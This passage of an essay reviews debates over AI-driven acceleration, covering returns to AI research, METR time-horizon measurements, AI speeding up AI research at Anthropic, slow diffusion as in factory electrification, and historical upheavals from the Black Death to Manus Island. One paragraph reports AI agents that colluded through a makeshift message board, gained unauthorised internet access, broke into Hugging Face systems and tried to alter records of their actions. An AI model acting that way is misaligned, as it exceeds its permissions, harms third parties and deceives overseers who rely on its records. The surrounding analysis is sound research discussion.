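- **Limited computing power and data.** Researchers need computers to test ideas, and models need material to learn from.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** If people still have to do one essential step, they may hold up all the others.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result.

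Economists have a way to measure the first friction. Chan and colleagues write the quality of AI software as *A* and the amount of research labour as *E*, and assume that software improves at the rate

*dA/dt* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, stays the same if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

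Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. The first nine doublings take 17 months in total. By then AI is advancing more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

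This result depends heavily on *r*, and the estimates of *r* are imprecise. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress fades. If λ were 0.62 instead of 1.40, *r* would be about 0.6, and the same nine doublings would take more than twelve years. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. But most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Whatever *r* is now, it must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

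A shortage of computing power could stop the loop even if *r* is high. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. The limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the models, but that it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, but Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has the data to settle the question. The 17-month figure is based on the assumption that computing power does not become a bottleneck.

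Their comparison of viruses and vaccines shows why an explosion would be dangerous even if AI helped defenders as much as attackers. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person after another. So a tenfold acceleration in biological design could shorten the time until an attack far more than the time until most people were protected.

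### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts each system's chance of success from the time a human needs. A system's time horizon is how long a human needs for tasks at which the system has a predicted 50 percent chance of success.

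A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

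METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in May 2026, they would reach about 500 hours, or three months of full-time human work, in early 2028. Extrapolating from earlier METR data, Chan and colleagues expect AI to handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

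The doubling time holds up well to reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do tasks, including on failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although some errors could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So part of the early growth was easier than it looked, but this matters less for recent models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

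It is less certain that the trend applies outside METR's tasks. Most of those tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, but warns that it may not extend to other work because the measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

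In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. If task length doubles every four months, a fixed 33-fold gap means a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If that persists, AI will take over real research much later than the extrapolations imply.

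The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from one company. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the estimate is 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

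If the central estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall progress comes partly from bigger computers, so doubling its pace would require methods to improve two to three times faster. Better methods depend on labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, speeding up methods by two to three times without more computing power takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's rough guess is that the multiple is now ten, because the researchers have already used up easy ideas at the faster rate. Anthropic's staff estimate that it is about twelve.

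Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. To them, a government official would seem to be awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison is rough because it rests on a simple model and one company's redacted data, but it suggests that the asymmetry MacAskill and Moorhouse describe may already exist on a small scale.

### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

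Someone could accept all this and still see little point in preparing. If a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, pursues aims that people never intended, it may take over, and nothing else will matter. If it does what people intend, they can ask it to solve their remaining problems. The only preparation worth doing would then be alignment, which means making sure that AI does what people intend.

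MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching harder for drugs by hand now will add little. They think most work on controlling nanotechnology can wait too. But they argue that other problems will arise before AI can solve them. For example, AI might disrupt public debate before it can help anyone govern the disruption. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A more capable system could not simply undo the takeover later, because the people who had seized power would control that system too. This seems a strong reason to act early, even if AI never becomes hostile.

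Some chances to act also disappear early. Countries are now forming the rules on autonomous weapons. Treaties take years to negotiate and can then last for decades, and the last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Politicians and chief executives often keep their jobs for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may still be in charge when it ends.

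Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they have some chance of controlling everything. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, although the average outcome is the same. They could agree in advance to share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to agree.

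A weakness of this argument is that early rules can be wrong and still last. A space treaty written by people who misjudged the technology might also have lasted 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that people in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the century's main challenges, and that their own list may be missing most of the technologies to come. So the case for deciding early who may hold power, and how others can remove them, is stronger than the case for writing detailed rules for technologies that do not exist yet.

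### Whether AI could speed up decisions as well

The asymmetry would shrink if AI sped up decisions as well as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help, since it could check claims, forecast the effects of a policy and find agreements that negotiators had missed. Rivals could even use AI delegates that exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and delete the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted around two months.

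This objection is strongest when both the danger and the remedy are software. Chan and colleagues think that AI could find and repair security flaws as fast as other AI exploited them, though companies that are slow to approve repairs would still fall behind. The objection is also strong when analysis causes most of a delay. If officials spend months estimating the effects of a rule and a few days choosing among the options, AI could remove nearly all the wait.

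It works less well when the delay comes from factories, clinics or consent. AI could have set out Kennedy's options in seconds, but he would still have had to choose one and persuade others to accept it. A legislature could shorten the public notice required of a drug regulator, but the notice exists to let people read a proposal and object, and they need time to do that. According to METR's evidence, AI has also improved fastest where answers are easy to check, and decisions about war, power or acceptable risk are hard to check. Officials may therefore get faster weapons and software some time before they get advice they have good reason to trust.

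Governments could avoid the remaining delay by letting AI decide, but people would then have less chance to notice mistakes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately but instead coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions.

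## The view that change spreads slowly and societies adapt

The compressed century would overwhelm people only if inventions came into use almost as fast as researchers produced them. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take much longer. They expect its effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

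### Why a capable system does not change society at once

"AI progress" can mean several things that happen at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for developing new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* for developing products that use them. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread into ordinary use. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and most of the economic effect comes in the last one. A laboratory could double its best model's abilities in a year while hospitals and courts hardly changed.

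The later limits come mostly from organisations, regulation and safety. A firm has to find out what a product is good for and then rearrange its work. Users and regulators want evidence before they accept a product whose mistakes could kill someone. AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so people have many chances to shape the result between a model's development and its effects. The paper argues that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself.

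They don't try to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and much of people's work consists of controlling it. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about life in an industrial society but futile to try to predict computers. Cowen is similarly agnostic about the distant future, but they worry less about this uncertainty than he does because they expect people to have time to look again.

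### How factories adopted electricity

The standard historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. Before electrification, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

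Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. By 1889, electric motors provided only about a quarter of one percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery. Many early users replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

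During the 1890s, some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and a few put a motor on every machine. Most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines, partly because they often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to prevail for nearly all large tools, but the group system still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

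Electricity's most obvious benefit, lower fuel use, was small. The group system typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs. The larger benefit came from rearranging the factory. Once the overhead shafts had gone, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them and use travelling cranes anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. To get that increase, an owner had to redesign the factory as well as buy the motors.

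Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. Their share rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. They argue that the shift started slowly largely because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes an earlier article in which Paul David wrote that industry also had to build up a body of architects and engineers who knew the new methods.

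Electricity became cheaper around the First World War as large regional utilities replaced small generators, which they could do partly because they had escaped regulation by individual towns. Wages also rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe ended, and firms invested heavily in new plants during the 1920s. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries, so the surge was not limited to a few exceptional firms.

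This history is good evidence that a superior technology can take decades to transform an economy, but weaker evidence that the transformation will be gradual once it starts. Someone in 1915 who judged electricity by its effect on manufacturing productivity would have been badly prepared for the 1920s. AI also faces fewer physical obstacles than electricity did, because many firms can start using it through computers they already own. But they may still need years to work out how to reorganise around it.

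### The position in November 2026

Prospect magazine summed up the 2025 essay as an argument that neither electricity nor the internet had required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics. In slides about the essay, Narayanan wrote of society's readiness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

Kapoor and colleagues sounded less comfortable in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They now write that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience". They regard alignment as one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected of them.

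Proponents of this view disagree with AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years, and with critics who mainly want to slow the improvement of AI. They think both groups pay too little attention to how capable models come to change society. They also disagree with people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. If clinical trials limit the benefits of AI in medicine, for example, proponents want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

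Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on settling, before an intelligence explosion, who may hold power after it, while Kapoor and colleagues put more on measuring what AI does, reforming institutions and limiting damage when something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would defeat any plan that depended on keeping them in a few trusted hands. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their 2025 essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

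### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for this kind of preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book mainly about regulating technology. Its chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* contrasts two ways to become safer. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, as when a government bans a drug. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear, as when an innovative drug industry develops treatments for new diseases.

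Wildavsky thought anticipation was better than resilience only if planners knew what danger was coming, when it would come, how to stop it and how much effort that would take, and then acted on that knowledge. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reduces these conditions to being able to predict the change and knowing what to do about it. If either was missing, Wildavsky preferred to rely more on resilience, because a mistaken precaution can do harm and use up resources that people will need later. A large asteroid on a known collision course would nearly meet his conditions, while the long-run effects of AI meet almost none.

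Wildavsky argued more broadly that a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks. If a firm tries a new process and fails, its competitors learn from the failure, so forbidding all such trials also prevents the learning. Shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, he applied the idea to energy in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He wanted a variety of energy sources so that a failure in one would not cripple the country, and he said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate. He also accepted that some anticipation was necessary, since relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond. He favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous events and dealing with the others as they came.

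Short thought that Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky argued that society had grown safer despite a stream of new hazards, and concluded that new technologies must increase safety more than they reduce it. But many of those hazards were discovered by scientists rather than introduced by industry, and Short credited some of the improvement in health to active government monitoring. The people harmed by an error may also not be the ones who benefit from the lesson. *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety* expresses considerable scepticism that less regulation and freer markets would make people safer.

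The main difficulty with rapid global disruption is that one failure may reach every part of the system at once. Short points out that backups work only if they don't fail together. A country can learn from a neighbour's mistake if the neighbour is hit first, but a fast pandemic may reach both before either has learned anything.

Wildavsky had recognised a related exception. He and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Bostrom's existential risks are of this kind. If such a danger is also unpredictable, Wildavsky's advice gives no clear answer, because people cannot recover from it and do not know enough to prevent it with confidence.

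### How fast AI is spreading

By late 2026, AI use was widespread in the United States but mostly light. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

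Electric motors took about 26 years from their first factory use to provide a quarter of the capacity for driving machinery, whereas a quarter of businesses were using AI about four years after the release of ChatGPT. This comparison overstates AI's relative spread, because a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work, while the figure for motors measures how much of the work they could do. Daily use is probably a better measure of how far jobs have changed. AI has spread much faster than electric motors did at first, but the figures do not yet show the kind of reorganisation that made electricity so productive.

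Adoption figures are little help in judging whether AI is speeding up its own development, because that development happens inside a few companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

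Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate as good ideas become harder to find. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it drew on a measured trend. But it covers only one company, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of pace on well-defined tasks.

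Kapoor and colleagues suspect that such tasks make AI look more capable than it is, because AI does much better where success is easy to check. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because one round of results cannot show how long the weakness will last.

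### Objections to relying on slow diffusion

Factory owners had to adopt electric motors to benefit from them, but a person who has never used AI could still catch a virus that someone else designed with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people can do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy. If so, slow adoption by businesses offers little protection, because one determined group may be able to cause such harm.

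Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an attack is a deployment of AI, and that attackers face bottlenecks too. A design for a virus is harmless until somebody makes the virus in a laboratory. Defenders can watch for that step, secure their computers and prepare to treat the sick without controlling who has the model. This is a good case for resilience, but it gives no reason to expect the harm to come slowly. Slow diffusion can also leave people exposed, because resilience depends on organisations that may be slow to adopt new defences. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for its ordinary work may take as long to adopt AI that protects its computers.

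A few powerful organisations could also use a new capability long before everyone else. Sarma and colleagues distinguish developing a capability from deploying it and from transforming society. An AI company can start using its own model on the day it finishes training, and an army could use one without waiting for schools and small businesses to catch up. These organisations have bottlenecks too (Google needs people for most code changes), but averages across the economy are still a poor guide to what the fastest users can do. Those users would matter most if a small group tried to seize power.

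The deepest disagreement is about whether AI could remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Factories had to wait while architects and engineers learned how to use electricity. Advanced AI, unlike an electric motor, might supply the expertise itself by redesigning a firm's work, writing software to connect old systems and training the staff. The forty-odd years that factories needed may therefore greatly overstate the delay for AI.

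Some delays have little to do with a lack of expertise. Owners kept their steam-powered factories because the buildings still worked, and a doctor who wants to know whether a drug is safe after five years may have to wait five years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the AI systems. The "should be" is a recommendation, not a prediction, because people can remove many of these limits. A company that fears losing to a rival may stop checking its AI's work, and a government may waive safety rules. Kapoor and colleagues want to shorten some delays, such as those in drug testing. This is consistent, since they want people to choose which delays to keep, but it means that slow change depends partly on societies maintaining it.

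Slow change can also do serious harm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI and gradually lose their influence, without any sudden disaster. They stress that delegation alone does not cause this loss, because people may keep the power to reverse the delegation. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety matters but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact.

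Events may show who is right about the pace of change. Sarma and colleagues propose signs that should make planners reconsider a long timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research. In August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level human supervision was well short of half but rising fast. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation institutions could make may come too late.

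### Where the three views part

Cowen, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could change the world greatly. They disagree on four questions, which also apply to other rapid disruptions.

1. Is there a useful precedent? Cowen finds radical change in history but hardly any in living memory. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that unprecedented speed would make past experience a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further and treat AI as another stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago.
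2. Will people act before the harm is visible? MacAskill and Moorhouse need governments to make some agreements early, while Cowen doubts that international cooperation to restrain AI is realistic. Resilience requires early action too, since somebody has to pay for spare capacity before an emergency.
3. Is a plan still valuable when it misses? Cowen treats every specific scenario as unlikely, and Wildavsky feared that wrong predictions would waste resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their list of challenges is incomplete but still think that preparing for the ones they can foresee is worthwhile.
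4. How fast can societies respond once they decide to act? Narayanan and Kapoor expect enough time to adjust as AI spreads. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some dangers to develop faster than institutions can decide, and Cowen thinks that nobody can know in advance how well people will cope.

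## Whether history holds a precedent

Cowen points to the printing press, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to the electric motor. Both inventions took decades or longer to change how most people lived. History also includes much faster upheavals, and the table compares six of them, including how much warning people had and how long they took to recover or adapt. The figures for the older cases are rough. For example, nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492.

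| Case | People affected | Speed | Reach | Warning | Recovery or adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | A third to a half of Europeans died, with heavy losses in the Middle East | Months in one town, about seven years overall | Europe, western Asia and North Africa | Weeks or months, as news ran ahead of the disease | England's population took nearly three centuries to regain its old level |
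| Americas after 1492 | Roughly a tenth of humanity, of whom perhaps nine in ten had died by 1600 | A few years in some places, over a century overall | Two continents | None for the first peoples struck | Many peoples never recovered |
| Meiji Japan, from 1868 | Nearly all Japanese, or 2 to 3 percent of humanity | Two or three decades | One country | About 15 years, from the arrival of American warships in 1853 | About a generation |
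| 1914 to 1945 | War, influenza or economic depression touched most of humanity | 31 years, with bursts of four to ten | Nearly worldwide, but very uneven | Years for the Second World War, little for the Depression | Western Europe regained its pre-war output by about 1950 |
| Manus Island, 1944–1953 | A few thousand people | Under ten years | One group of islands | Almost none | Under ten years, by Margaret Mead's account |
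| Soviet collapse, 1989–1991 | About 290 million people, or 5 percent of humanity | About three years | One state and its allies | Very few people foresaw it | Russia's output took until the mid-2000s to regain its 1990 level |

None of the six was both fast and worldwide. The plague never reached the Americas. The years from 1914 to 1945 came closest to affecting everyone, but that period lasted half a lifetime. The Soviet Union fell apart very quickly, but other countries could still lend its successors money and sell them food. *From Regions to the World*, a comparative history of crises since the third century, describes a similar pattern in which severe crises stayed regional, even when a worldwide natural event set off several at once.

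### The Black Death in England and Egypt

Plague reached Alexandria in 1347 and England in 1348. It killed perhaps a third or more of the people in both Egypt and England, but survivors in the two countries fared very differently.

In England, labour was suddenly scarce. The government tried to hold wages at their old level with an ordinance in 1349 and a statute in 1351. Landlords who needed workers for the harvest often paid more anyway, and over the next century real wages rose and serfdom faded. In Egypt, by contrast, the authorities mostly responded with repression and no wealth changed hands, according to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, a summary of research on historical crises by FJehn (2024). *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, by Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, recounts that the Mamluks, the military caste that ruled Egypt, put money and labour into monuments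 to themselves instead of relief.

Hoyer and colleagues oversimplify when they connect these choices to civil war, the murder of the sultan and, "not long after", the collapse of the Mamluk empire. The Mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived. Egypt was also at a physical disadvantage because its farms depended on canals and dykes that villagers had to repair every year. When the villagers died, the land deteriorated, whereas English farmers could abandon their worst soil and keep the best. Reform also came to England largely because its rulers failed to prevent it.

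Still, the comparison shows that the size and speed of a shock do not determine its outcome. The plague also shows how long people can take to find a useful response. In 1377, thirty years after the disease reached the Mediterranean, the port of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began making travellers from infected places wait outside the city for a month. By then the city had been able to learn from several outbreaks.

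### The Americas after 1492

In the Americas, a new disaster usually struck before people had recovered from the last one. Spanish officials counted about 60,000 Taíno, the native people of Hispaniola, in 1508 and fewer than 30,000 in 1514. Smallpox did not arrive until 1518, so forced labour, hunger, violence and other diseases had already caused many of the deaths.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac about 80 days into his reign. Hernán Cortés and his native allies took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521, little more than two years after he landed. Other great epidemics followed in 1545 and 1576. In the Andes, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s. Two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession, and Francisco Pizarro captured the winner in 1532.

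People did adapt where they could. The Tlaxcalans allied with the Spanish against the Aztecs and kept unusual privileges for generations. The Inca who held out at Vilcabamba until 1572 learned to fight with captured horses and guns. But adaptation needs survivors well enough to work and leaders with some control over land and labour. Diseases to which nobody was immune struck whole households at once, so there might be no one to carry water or bring in the crops, and the conquerors took control of much of what remained. Buijs and colleagues describe how one disaster leaves people more exposed to the next, and this was an extreme case that the outsiders mostly made worse.

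Whether a disruption is unprecedented may also depend on whom it affects. Cowen was writing about Americans who had grown up in safety, and his claim fits Native Americans much less well. In 1837, smallpox killed all but one or two hundred of the Mandan, a farming people on the upper Missouri who had numbered well over a thousand a few months earlier. Governments in the United States, Canada and Australia took indigenous children from their families well into the twentieth century. Canada's last federally funded residential schools closed only in the 1990s, and many people who attended such schools as children are still alive.

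Some living people have seen a whole way of life come under attack, but the people who write national emergency plans mostly come from societies that did the disrupting or came through it well. Indigenous experience shows what can happen when the outside world does not help. It does not show how the world would cope if every society were in trouble at once, because the colonising states kept functioning.

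### Manus Island

The best-known argument that very fast change can go well rests on the Manus people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. The anthropologist Margaret Mead studied them in 1928, when they lived in houses on stilts over a lagoon. Heavy obligations to exchange goods and fear of the spirits of dead relatives dominated their adult lives. Kirkus Reviews describes them as people "allowed joy only in childhood".

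In 1944, American forces took the islands from Japan and built a huge base there. The Manus met large numbers of soldiers, who had machines and supplies on a scale they had never seen. The soldiers' generosity and concern for individuals impressed them. After the war, a local leader named Paliau organised a movement to remake Manus society. For a time, a religious excitement swept the villages, and people threw away their possessions because they expected ships to bring them a cargo of new ones. Mead recalls in NET Festival's *Margaret Mead's New Guinea Journal* that when the excitement subsided, they were ready to take practical steps. By the time she returned in 1953, the people of the village she knew best had moved ashore and set up a school and a council.

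In *New Lives for Old*, Mead (1956) concluded that rapid change can be better than piecemeal change. She reasoned that the parts of a way of life support one another, so changing only a few of them produces discord. People who take up wage labour but keep the old marriage debts, for instance, might carry the burdens of both systems. If she was right, slowing a change could sometimes do harm, and Toffler's limit on how much change people can absorb would depend on whether the changes fit together.

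Mead's evidence is a single society of a few thousand people, whom she did not see again until about seven years after Paliau's movement began. Her chapter titles also suggest that much depended on luck. She calls the arrival of the American army "the unforeseeable" and Paliau "the man who met the hour".

The Manus also had a working model to copy. So did Meiji Japan, whose government sent leading ministers to tour the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and borrowed heavily from French and German law. Even so, the government had to put down a major samurai rebellion in 1877. Both societies moved quickly towards something that already existed elsewhere, whereas a world changing faster than ever before would have no other society to copy.

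### How quickly the world economy has changed speed

Plagues and conquests show how people cope with shocks, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a sustained acceleration. The closest thing to a record of past accelerations is the history of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson assembled 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He then fitted a curve of several growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time, and preferred the version with three modes.

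| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd. World output was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and his model treats that as the middle of a long handover from a slower mode to a faster one. To allow for handovers of different lengths, he combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

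(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, this is a simple sum, as if two economies were growing side by side. When *a* is very large, only the bigger of the two matters, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate. When *a* is small, the change is gradual. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

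Even the abrupt transition was slow for the people living through it. Farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they dominated. If world output doubles every 909 years, it grows by about 2.3 percent in thirty years, too little for any farmer to notice. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output since the year 0 has taken. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and later ones have taken 20 years or more.

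The fastest doubling of world output anyone has lived through took 15 years. Output doubled between four and five times from 1925 to 2025, so if the economy had kept pace with MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, it would have doubled about every two years. Growth did not keep accelerating after 1975, which gives some support to those who expect AI to fit into familiar rates of change. A report by Open Philanthropy grants that growth of 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years, is far outside the observed range, but argues that 120 years of fairly steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase.

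Hanson also asked what would happen if the next change of speed resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred model, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. He counts the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Dividing 6.3 years by factors of that size gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of another version of the paper gives a doubling time of days, not weeks.

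The main reason to distrust this forecast is that his own alternative model, a sum of four exponentials, fits the data almost as well but can give a doubling time that differs from the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred. The alternative has an average error of 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the first model. The same forecasting method applied to it gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

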